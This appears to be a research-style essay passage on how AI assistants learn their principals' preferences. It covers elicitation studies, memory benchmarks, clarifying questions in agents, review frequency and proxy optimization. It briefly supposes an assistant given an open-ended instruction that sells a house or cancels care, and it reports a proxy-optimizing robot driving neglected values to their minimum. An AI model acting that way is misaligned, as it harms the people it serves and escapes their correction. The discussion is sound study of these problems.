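Forcing her to answer could make matters worse. People who help train language models often have to pick the better of two answers, even when they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an AI learning from her, since she may pick differently on different days. This matters because, in the paper's models, an AI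 always defers to a fully rational person but may not defer to one who makes mistakes, especially if it is certain about what she wants. The paper concludes that the AI has to allow for incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't mistake indecision like Kay's for error.

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble for an assistant that checks each step with the person it is helping. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, Abraham can reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may just as reasonably turn back. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, so he ends up worse off than if he had refused to go, even though he could defend each decision when he made it.

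The family could do the same thing more slowly. If the parents can't rank moving against staying, they might tell the assistant in March to sell the house and in June that they are staying after all. They would end up renting a flat around the corner from the home they used to own. The assistant would have followed their preferences both times. It could have warned them in March without knowing how to compare the two cities, because it only needed to know that, if they stayed, they would rather live in their own house.

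## How many questions does it take to learn what matters about one person?

With a single question, an assistant could have learned enough to warn the family about selling their house. It would need more answers to do more for them. Choosing between two flats might only require asking whether the parents want another child. Choosing well among all the flats in a city would require learning how they weigh space, quiet, price and commuting. Running their affairs for ten years would also require knowing how they weigh these things against the grandmother's care and their own careers.

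Researchers have reported needing encouragingly few answers, such as ten or fifteen, but only to learn what matters about a person for one task (a particular choice) or one domain (a kind of choice that keeps coming up). In many of the studies, language models playing invented characters took the place of real people.

### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues gave 388 people up to five minutes each to convey their preferences in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like email addresses. Some wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. Others answered open questions, answered yes-or-no questions or judged invented cases, all generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In the articles domain, two more groups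 judged real articles from a fixed pool. GPT-4 then predicted each person's verdicts on new cases from their responses.

The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in every domain, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the invented cases. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraph in all three domains, but there were too few participants to be sure of this for moral judgments. Participants generally found answering questions less tiring than writing.

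This may be partly because people don't notice what they have left out. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. People who had described their taste in articles rated how well their description covered their preferences at an average of 5.3 out of 7. After they saw the test cases, the average fell to 3.9.

Five minutes was enough to learn about one domain, which was small in the case of the stolen bread. Someone's taste in articles reveals little about when she would forgive a theft. Li and colleagues also replaced their participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. The results roughly matched those from real people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning. Simulated users may therefore be least reliable on the questions closest to a person's values, and most of the later studies use them.

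### A person as a few weights

An assistant can manage with fewer answers if it already knows how people tend to differ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people judge a language model's answers along a few shared dimensions, such as length and formality, and differ in how much they care about each. A *base reward function* φ scores an answer *y* to a request *x* on one dimension, and λ is the weight a particular person gives to that dimension. Her overall reward for the answer is:

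r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λₙφₙ(x, y)

The probability that she prefers *y* to another answer *y′* is:

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in reward into a probability, with no difference giving one half.

Suppose the only dimensions are brevity and formality. One answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for formality, while another scores 0 and 1. Someone who gives both dimensions a weight of 1 has rewards of 2 and 1, so she picks the short answer about 73% of the time. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 0.2 and formality a weight of 1 has rewards of 0.4 and 1, and picks the short answer about 35% of the time.

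The system learns the base functions once, from many people's judgments of the same pairs of answers. For a new person, it has to find only the weights. It shows her a pair of answers, updates its estimate based on her choice, and then looks for another pair for which the weights that still fit her choices give the most different predictions. In one test, the system learned as much from 15 questions chosen this way as from more than 40 chosen at random.

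In a small experiment with real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers, and the system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 pairs. In the remaining pairs, one answer was OpenAI's GPT-4o's normal reply and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. So 15 comparisons were enough for a noticeable improvement in one domain, the style of a chatbot's replies.

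The paper's other results depend wholly or partly on language models standing in for people. In one test, the adapted answers won 77% of comparisons after five answers from a simulated user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. But each simulated user had two traits, drawn from seven pairs of opposites such as liking long or short answers, so there were 84 possible users. Seven perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, answered reliably, could tell them all apart, because seven answers can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways. With so few possible users, it isn't surprising that answers beyond the tenth added little.

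Telling N kinds of people apart takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers, so twenty answers can distinguish at most about a million kinds. If people differ on 30 independent yes-or-no matters, there are about a billion kinds, and no method can identify someone's kind for certain with fewer than 30 answers. Shenfeld and colleagues can use fewer because people's preferences aren't independent, so an answer about one thing is evidence about others.

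This shortcut fails for preferences that the shared dimensions don't capture. No weights on size, price and commuting time can represent a widow's promise to stay in her house. If she answered more questions of the same kind, the assistant would only become more confident in the wrong weights.

The assistant should also track how sure it is of what it has learned about a person. Shenfeld and colleagues use uncertainty about the weights to choose questions, but then write responses using only the single best estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for reducing each user to a point with no measure of uncertainty. Christiano's case for local preferences depends on an assistant that asks when it is unsure, and an assistant can't do that if it treats a guess from three answers like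 a fact learned from three hundred.

### Why hard choices reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give a mathematical reason to pay attention to difficult decisions. Their running example is a doctor in an emergency room who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the patient is having a heart attack with probability *q*, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). The doctor should therefore treat when:

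q ≥ c

A doctor who starts treating at a 20% chance of a heart attack regards missing one as four times as bad as treating a patient unnecessarily. Someone could work this out by watching her treat patients at 25% and send them home at 15%. If every test were conclusive, though, she would treat exactly the patients who were ill. A doctor with completely different priorities would do the same, so watching either of them would reveal nothing about *c*.

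Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs in order to find *c* to within ε grows in proportion to:

1 / (p_c × ε)

Here p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. Leaving out constants, if the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about 20 decisions to find *c* to within 0.05. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it takes about 200. These figures are for learning one trade-off in one task, and they come from a proof rather than an experiment with doctors.

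The same idea helps in choosing questions. An assistant learns little by asking the parents whether they would like a good school, because nearly all parents would. It learns more by asking whether they would add ten minutes to their commute for one, then twenty, until they hesitate. Further answers have no value once they could no longer change which house is best, so the assistant should stop asking at that point.

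The proof assumes that the observer knows how likely each outcome was given what the doctor saw. Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can sometimes recover *c* even if the doctor makes systematic mistakes, such as ignoring part of a patient's record. But an assistant that watches the parents buy a house in a doubtful neighbourhood may not know what they expected. They might care little about the neighbourhood, or might have wrongly believed it was fine.

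### Remembering a preference and acting on it

A person's answers are useful only if the assistant acts on them later, often in a conversation about something else. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 scripted preferences on everyday topics. In one example, a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks for New Orleans travel tips, which would ordinarily include jazz clubs. When ten turns of unrelated conversation came between the preference and the request, most of the models followed users' preferences less than 10% of the time.

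A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences often made a large difference. The results for questions about restaurants while travelling were:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, Gemini could evidently find the preference when reminded to, but didn't do so otherwise. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude. These models are from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones.

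Using a preference can also require knowing the reason for it. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark in which 20 invented people change their preferences over as many as 60 conversations. In one example, a user likes a yoga class because it meets at the same time every week, and later complains of having no time to cook. The right reply suggests a weekly meal delivery, because the user likes routine. The best models of early 2025 chose the right reply from four options about half the time. They scored 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking changes, but only 30–50% when they had to fit a reply to the user's latest situation.

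People mostly reveal their preferences in passing, such as in an email they want an assistant to polish. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) recreated this with 1,000 invented people. GPT-5 and other OpenAI models scored between about 37% and 55% on its questions, and tended to do worse when a person's tastes contradicted stereotypes about people like them. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 55% using only a 2,000-token summary of each person (perhaps 1,500 words) instead of a 32,000-token history. So an assistant may not need to store much about a person to answer such questions, provided it can tell what will matter later.

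These tests leave it unclear whether a model that gives a bad answer has forgotten the preference or has failed to use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested both on the same 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated people. They asked each of 16 systems a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In a separate session, they gave the system a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. They then calculated:

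utilization rate = preferences both recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of the preferences that users had stated directly, but only 49% of those mentioned in passing. The best systems acted on at most about two-thirds of what they recalled. They did especially badly with preferences about health and therapy, where a mistake could do the most harm.

How a system stores information also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini had the whole conversation history, it acted on 16% of the preferences it recalled. With Mem0, a program that extracts separate facts from conversations, it acted on 55%. Asking the user more questions wouldn't have fixed the problem, since the model already had the answers.

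### When a preference doesn't apply

Newer models sometimes follow a preference when they shouldn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the model should follow the preference in only one of the situations. In one pair, the user insists on hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to buy at a market. They can afford it in one situation, but in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from an urn.

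When the models wrote their own replies, they used the preference in both situations 71–92% of the time, but both replies suited their situations in only 4–18% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues scored. For example, when the user had too little credit, Claude Opus 5 suggested skipping the urn and getting coffee later from another shop, although it correctly picked the reply recommending the urn when it had four to choose from.

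The test is strict because Lu and colleagues left out replies that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one thing for a user who is alone and another for a user with company. An unsure assistant might reasonably reply that way. GPT-5.5 generated the situations, and another language model judged the written replies. A real coffee lover might also agree with Claude about the urn. That depends on how strongly they hold the preference, and the assistant can't tell that from "only hand-poured coffee". It needs to know both that the person likes good coffee and what they would give up for it.

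People also have preferences about how an assistant should deal with them, and these can change. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models and found that none of the current approaches could reliably keep up with such changes. If an assistant forgets when a person is willing to answer questions, it will have more trouble getting further answers from them.

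### Knowing which answers are missing

Suppose a home assistant estimates a 50% chance that its owner wants the blinds closed. It might never have seen her with the sun in her eyes, or it might have watched her for months and found that she closes the blinds half the time. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that assistants should distinguish these cases before they act or ask. Their paper proposes this as a research direction and reports no experiments.

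In a standard calculation, the assistant starts by treating every possible frequency with which she closes the blinds as equally likely. Seeing her close them once raises its estimate from 50% to 67%. If it has already seen her close them on 100 afternoons and leave them open on 100, one more closing raises the estimate only to 50.2%, so another question about what she usually wants would be nearly useless. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant instead ask about the situation, such as whether she is working at her screen, or choose an action that is easy to undo. It may also have to accept that she, like Kay with her holiday and her painting course, has no fixed preference.

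Even a definite no can be hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant sends the parents a complete plan for the move, with dates, schools, a temporary flat and a new mortgage. If they reject it, they may dislike the plan, or they may have had no time to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that a user accepts a proposal as:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ × g(d)])

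ΔV is how much better the proposal is by the user's standards, *d* is how far it differs from the current plan, and g(d) is the effort of evaluating a change that large. ρ is how much that effort deters the user, and κ is how decisively they respond.

In the paper's illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the effort is d² and the gain is simply d. The user accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, a change of size 2 half the time, and a change of size 3 about 18% of the time. The information that a response gives about ρ is:

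κ² × g(d)² × p(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of acceptance. This comes to about 0.2 for a change of size 1, 4 for size 2 and 12 for size 3, which is close to the maximum. The most informative proposal is therefore one that the user will probably reject. It mostly reveals how large a change the user can cope with, though, and not what they value.

Zhu and colleagues used simulated users to test an assistant that plans two proposals ahead. When the effort of evaluating proposals was the main obstacle, it did better than assistants that ignored that effort. Each simulation covered a single task, so the results don't show whether patience learned in one task carries over to another. In the family's case, after the parents reject the whole plan, the assistant could offer just the temporary flat before concluding that they don't want to move.

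### From one domain to a whole person

None of these studies measures how many answers it takes to learn a person's values as a whole. The two PersonaMem benchmarks cover the widest range of topics, but they test whether a model can use particular preferences, not whether it can weigh all of them against each other. A model could recall that a mother loves her job and wants to live near her parents, yet be unable to predict which she would give up for the other.

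Rough arithmetic suggests that learning about each part of the family's life separately isn't enough. Suppose, optimistically, that an assistant could learn what the family wants in ten parts of its life with 15 answers per part. After 150 answers, it still wouldn't know how much the family values a better house compared with better care for the grandmother. If the family's utility is a sum with one term for each part, learning nine trade-offs between parts would put all ten on the same scale. If the parts affect one another, as bedrooms and plans for children do, there are 45 pairs to consider, as well as larger combinations.

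Those trade-offs are also the hardest to learn by watching. The doctor in the emergency room makes decisions about heart attacks all the time, so an observer could see 20 close decisions fairly soon. A family may have to choose between a house and a grandmother's care only once, so the assistant would have to ask them about imaginary cases. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may find such comparisons hard to judge in the abstract.

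## Do longer tasks demand more knowledge of the principal?

An assistant doesn't have to ask the family about every comparison before the move begins. It can learn many of their preferences as they become relevant, and more will become relevant in a longer job. But the length of a task is different from the range of values it involves. Paying a woman's gas bill every month for ten years requires hardly any knowledge of her, while choosing a care home for her might take an afternoon and involve almost everything she cares about.

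### How unstated preferences add up

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each step of a job has a 2% chance of touching a preference that the principal never stated. The probability that *n* steps touch none is:

0.98ⁿ

The probability that an assistant needs to know nothing beyond its instructions is 0.82 for a task of 10 steps and 0.02 for one of 200. An assistant that knows only its instructions will probably get through a short errand, but it almost certainly won't get through a long project.

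The number of *different* preferences grows more slowly. Suppose there are only 50 of them, all equally likely to come up. Each then has a 0.04% chance of arising at any step, and the expected number that have arisen at least once after *n* steps is:

50 × (1 − 0.9996ⁿ)

| Steps | Times an unstated preference comes up | Different preferences among them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 32 |
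| 10,000 | 200 | 49 |

At first, nearly every preference that comes up is new. After 10,000 steps almost none are, and the next 10,000 steps add only about one new preference.

The illustration assumes that every step is equally risky and independent of the others, but most of the steps after the parents choose a street follow from that choice. It also assumes that all 50 preferences are equally common, but some are rare, like the widow's promise to stay in her house, so the count would keep rising for longer. And a step can involve a preference without the assistant getting it wrong. If the assistant's general knowledge of people gives it the right answer nine times in ten, the chance of a mistake at each step falls to 0.2%, and it gets through 200 steps without a mistake about two-thirds of the time.

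The figure of 50 depends on what the job includes, not on how long it lasts. Paying the gas bill for another ten years wouldn't raise the figure, but taking over the woman's medical care would.

### Instructions and descriptions

A longer task may also require a different kind of knowledge. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of things a person can tell an assistant. An *instruction* names an action, such as picking the spotted red mushroom. A *description* gives the value of a feature, such as how good it is for a mushroom to be green.

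Their model is a *contextual bandit*, which is a series of separate choices where nothing the agent picks affects what it can pick next. A tourist visits several patches of three mushrooms and takes one from each. A mushroom's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its pattern. A guide who knows these values can see only the first patch, and she can tell the tourist only one thing. If H is the number of patches the tourist will visit, the guide chooses what to say by maximizing:

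(1/H) × (value in the patch she can see) + (1 − 1/H) × (average value in the patches she can't)

H works like a task horizon. When H = 1, she supervises the tourist's only choice, and as H grows, the tourist has to make more of the choices alone.

Suppose a green cap adds 2 points to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2 and red adds nothing, while spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and a plain cap adds nothing. The first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a striped blue one worth −3. If the guide tells the tourist to pick the spotted red one, the tourist earns 1 point there. Only one later patch in three will contain that mushroom, and in the others the tourist picks at random, so the tourist averages 0.25 points per later patch. If the guide instead says that green is worth 2, the tourist has to guess in the first patch, which has no green mushroom, and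 averages −1 there but about 1.29 in each later patch. The instruction is therefore better over one patch, by 1 to −1, but the description is better over four, by 2.86 to 1.75.

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a guide with every possible first patch. Instructions did best at H = 1, and at long horizons a guide who could use both gave only descriptions. They then asked people to be the guide. The 99 participants who passed comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches. Participants never learned how the tourists did, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both.

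An assistant can learn something from the form a person chooses. Somebody who gives an instruction probably has only the present occasion in mind, so the assistant shouldn't infer much from it. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers both the speaker's values and how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Using the participants' remarks, it earned 0.94 points per future patch, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took each remark literally. Listeners that assumed the same horizon for every speaker did worse than the one that inferred it.

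Telling someone who manages a woman's affairs to "decline Thursday's appointment" helps once, but telling them that "she never misses lunch with her friends" helps for years. So the longer an assistant works alone, the more it gains from knowing what its principal values. That knowledge is still far from a complete model, since each description in the experiment gave the value of only one feature. The mushroom task also makes descriptions look easier to use than they usually are, because both sides already knew the full list of colours and patterns, and no choice had lasting effects. A family choosing a city doesn't start with a full list of the features that matter, and its choice does have lasting effects.

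### Planning less far ahead

An assistant that works alone for ten years doesn't have to plan ten years ahead. If it knows little about its principal, it may do better by planning over a shorter period than the one the principal cares about.

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) studies this question for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches someone act and works out a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Most methods assume the AI knows how heavily the person discounts the future, and have it use the same discount. Xu and colleagues let the AI use a different one, which they call the *effective horizon*.

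As in the Bellman equation, γ sets how much later rewards count. A planner with γ = 0.9 looks roughly ten steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.99 roughly a hundred. If the person's own discount factor is γ₀ and the largest reward at any step is R, then with high probability the AI loses at most:

2R × e / (1 − γ)² + R × (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

The first term is the loss from getting the person's rewards wrong, and *e* gets smaller as the AI observes more choices. The second term is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when γ equals γ₀. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.99. If the AI also uses 0.99, it loses nothing from short-sightedness, but the formula multiplies *e* by 20,000R. If it uses 0.9, the formula multiplies *e* by only 200R but adds a short-sightedness loss of up to 90R. These worst-case limits are too loose to use as forecasts, but they show a trade-off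 between the two errors.

The quantity *e* also grows with the number of ways of behaving that could be best for somebody, which rises with the horizon. Suppose a woman turns down a dinner invitation. If only this evening matters to her, she would probably rather stay at home. If the next ten years matter, she might be saving money, protecting her health or avoiding one of the guests. An observer who has seen only a few evenings could easily choose the wrong long-term explanation and then apply it everywhere.

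Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of small grid world, in which the expert's discount factor was 0.99. In all four, and for every amount of data they tried, the AI's learned behaviour differed from the expert's on the fewest squares when the AI used a discount factor below 0.99. The AI could find a good discount factor by setting aside a fifth of the observations and checking which value predicted them best.

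But less data didn't always favour a shorter horizon. With very few observations, the best horizon was fairly long, because looking ahead let the AI guess what the expert would do on squares it had never seen them visit. The best horizon was shorter with a moderate amount of data and longer again with plenty.

The experts in these tests always acted perfectly, unlike real people, and counting mismatched moves gives a slight detour the same weight as a disaster. Still, the result suggests how an assistant could handle a long job with limited knowledge. If it has seen only a few months of a woman's spending, it could keep her savings safe and accessible for the next year or two instead of locking them into a thirty-year plan for a legacy she may not want. But a short-sighted assistant ignores things that matter only later. When helping a family choose a neighbourhood, it wouldn't consider the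 secondary school their daughter will need in eight years.

### Many tasks for the same person

The levelling off in the table of unstated preferences also has a more rigorous version. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that does one task after another for the same person. In each task, the reward is:

θ + R

The agent knows R, the reward for the task itself, such as points for parking a car. It has to learn θ, which is what the person cares about in every task. The paper's examples of θ include courtesy to other drivers, staying healthy, being financially secure and not breaking moral or legal principles, so θ covers much of what people usually call values.

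The agent can't choose its tasks, and they may be as awkward as possible. Each one goes like this:

1. The agent proposes a way of doing the task.
2. The person compares the proposal with the best way. If it falls short by less than a small amount ε, she is satisfied.
3. If it falls short by more, she is surprised, and she shows the agent what she would have done.

The agent keeps track of every θ that could still be right, using an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains them all, and it acts as if the θ at the centre were the true one. A surprise rules out half of the ellipsoid. The agent then draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half. The true θ always stays inside, along with a small region around it that no surprise can rule out, so the shrinking has to stop eventually. If θ gives weights to *d* different features, the total number of surprises can't be more than:

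2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

With ε = 0.1, this comes to about 48 surprises for two features and about 1,065 for ten. The formula doesn't include the number of tasks, so an agent could do a million tasks for the same person without going over the limit. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the limit. Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of surprises grows at least in proportion to *d* whatever method the agent uses. In this setting, then, how much the agent has to learn depends on the number of features, and the number of tasks affects only how soon it has to learn it.

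The agent can also stop surprising the person without learning θ. If the same task keeps coming up, for example, it can copy her first demonstration, even though many different values would explain it. Amin and colleagues show that once the agent could not surprise her on any possible task, it must know every weight to within ε. An agent therefore needs a nearly complete model to handle every possible task, but it can do with less if it only has to handle the tasks that actually come up.

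An agent that could design its own tasks would learn much faster, because each task could test every weight at once. The number of demonstrations it needed wouldn't depend on the number of features. But a human principal would have to act out a series of very artificial situations.

The main weakness of the result is that the person has to check every task. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because she only has to say whether the agent did well enough, and because a shortfall she never notices arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. A family that never hears of the best house would have good reason to disagree. The result also limits only the number of surprises, not how bad they are, so selling the widow's house counts the same as parking too close to a neighbour. It also assumes that θ stays the same while the agent works for her.

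### Agents with missing instructions

Researchers have tested how missing information affects language-model agents by removing details from tasks the agents could do. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 500 real reports of software problems so that each still described the general problem but left out what a programmer would need to fix it. An agent then worked from the full report, from the vague one, or from the vague one with a chance to question a simulated user. The simulated user was also GPT-4o, with access to the full report.

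All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. For the stronger models, a few answers therefore made up for most of the missing information, but no model matched its success rate with full reports.

In that test, the instructions required the models to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also mixed full and vague reports and let the models decide whether to ask. With a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the vague reports. Telling it that its success depended on asking reduced this to 18%, and it still rarely asked about the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, however strongly the researchers encouraged it. With more encouragement, Llama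 asked about almost every report, whether or not anything was missing. Several of these models were much better at using an answer than at recognizing when they needed one.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested newer models on longer work, which they define as dozens to hundreds of actions in a row. They deleted one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and let the agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. On tasks that involve choosing and using various software tools, the models succeeded in at least one of three attempts this often:

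| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, can't ask | Details missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |

The first column is high because the researchers kept only tasks that three of these models could do with full instructions. Results varied on the other benchmarks. In software repair, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% by asking questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs and stayed at 79%. In a simulated office, no model gained more than about seven percentage points.

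Pu and colleagues also compared tasks that lacked one detail with tasks that lacked two. Without asking questions, the five models succeeded on average about 51% of the time with one detail missing and 39% with two. If each missing detail had independently ruined the same share of tasks, only about a quarter would have succeeded with two missing. Success therefore fell more slowly than the 2% illustration would suggest, although the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different tasks. When the models could ask questions, they did about as well with two details missing as with one, at 73% and 71%, which suggests that a good conversation can supply more than one missing detail.

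A vague phrase such as "the file" could be more harmful than leaving the detail out, because the agent would confidently choose the wrong file instead of noticing that it had to ask. A request for "somewhere nice for the family" could mislead an assistant in the same way.

Neither benchmark shows whether length itself creates a need for more knowledge, because neither varied the length of a task while keeping the missing details the same. Most of those details were facts about the job, such as which file to use, who should receive a report or what counts as a top customer. An agent with a complete model of its principal's values still wouldn't know which file she meant. These results support the view that assistants need good information about the task and the judgment to ask for it, at least when the task has a definite right answer and the user knows it.

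### More frequent check-ins

A principal can turn a long job into a series of short ones by reviewing the work more often. Suppose that each of 200 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, and that after the first mistake in a stretch, everything up to the next review has to be done again. Suppose also that each review takes as much effort as four steps of the work. Assuming the second attempt goes well, the average costs are:

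| Steps between reviews | Steps done again | Number of reviews | Total cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 20 | 101 |
| 20 | 37 | 10 | 77 |
| 50 | 75 | 4 | 91 |
| 200 | 152 | 1 | 156 |

Reviewing every 20 steps takes the least total effort of these options. If a review took as much effort as one step, reviewing every 10 steps would be better, and if it took as much as 20 steps, every 50 would be. An assistant that knows the principal well makes fewer mistakes, so it can go longer between reviews for the same total effort. A principal who hates interruptions therefore has more reason to spend time at the start explaining what she wants.

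Pu and colleagues write that an interruption breaks the user's concentration and holds up the work until they reply, and that too many questions can make them lose confidence in the agent. To see how agents respond to these drawbacks, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user over 300 runs. When told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive who should be disturbed only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, about two-thirds of the improvement with less than half as many questions. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points, so the 80 extra questions it asked the patient user added only about two points.

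Asking doesn't necessarily save the agent work, either. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved more problems when it could ask questions, but it took about 75 steps per problem, compared with 65 when it couldn't ask.

If the assistant has already sold the family's house, they can't get it back at the next review, however often they check in. An assistant should therefore time its check-ins by what it is about to do as well as by how many steps have passed. It should stop to check with the family before selling the house, even if their last review was an hour ago.

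The woman who has had a stroke may not be able to review anything. Without corrections, an assistant can repeat the same mistake every month, so errors can keep accumulating even after new preferences stop appearing. In the 2% illustration, 10,000 steps would give it about 200 chances to go wrong, involving only about 49 different preferences. If it learned 30 of the 50 preferences from her daughter before it started, it would have about 80 chances to go wrong.

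## What changes when the task is open-ended?

The woman's daughter can also prevent mistakes by giving the assistant less to decide. Paying her mother's bills leaves it few choices, even over ten years. But "make the most of Mum's money" is a much more open-ended instruction, and within a week the assistant could rent out the spare room, cancel the physiotherapist and put the house up for sale.

How hard the assistant searches also matters. An assistant that thinks of three plans will probably pick something ordinary, but one that compares a million will find the plan that scores best on whatever it is measuring and, like the Outcome Pump, may choose something nobody thought to forbid.

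### Leaving things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about L attributes of the world. She wants more of each, but resources are limited, so eventually she can have more of one only by accepting less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. She has to act through a robot, and she can tell it about only some of the attributes. The robot tries to increase a *proxy*, a function that depends only on those attributes.

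"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot optimizes a proxy for a person's values and its changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could take resources from it, use them to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement, total value rose for a while, levelled off and then fell. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, the site ended up worse than it started.

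An example with invented numbers shows how bad this can get. Suppose the woman who had a stroke has 10 units of income a year. The assistant divides it between her savings, *x*, and her daily life, *y*, which includes heating, physiotherapy and taxis to lunch. Her utility is:

U = ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10

The logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The best split is (5, 5), which is worth 3.22. If the daughter has asked only for higher savings, the proxy counts *x* and ignores *y*. At (9.9, 0.1), the savings have almost doubled, but the woman's utility has fallen to −0.01. As *y* gets closer to 0, her utility falls without limit.

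Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when such a loss is certain. First, for any level of utility *u*, the states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Diminishing returns, as in the woman's case, are a typical reason for this. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, the robot will eventually push utility below any chosen level.

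In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that compactness rules out anyone for whom things can only get so bad. He also points out that a high enough minimum can protect the person. If a standing order always puts at least 2 units towards the woman's daily life, the assistant can't take her below (8, 2), which is worth 2.77. In Neth's own example, a person's utility is the sum of two good things, and the proxy counts only one of them. Someone who starts with 2 of each goes from a total of 4 to about 4.25, a slight gain, while someone who starts with 3 of each drops from 6 to the same 4.25.

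Neth prefers a condition he calls *Actual Balance*, which holds when some neglected feature is currently above its lowest level and every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present. Pursuing the proxy as far as possible is then worse than doing nothing. The condition would hold for the woman if no amount of savings could make up for having no heating and no visitors.

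### Breadth and search together

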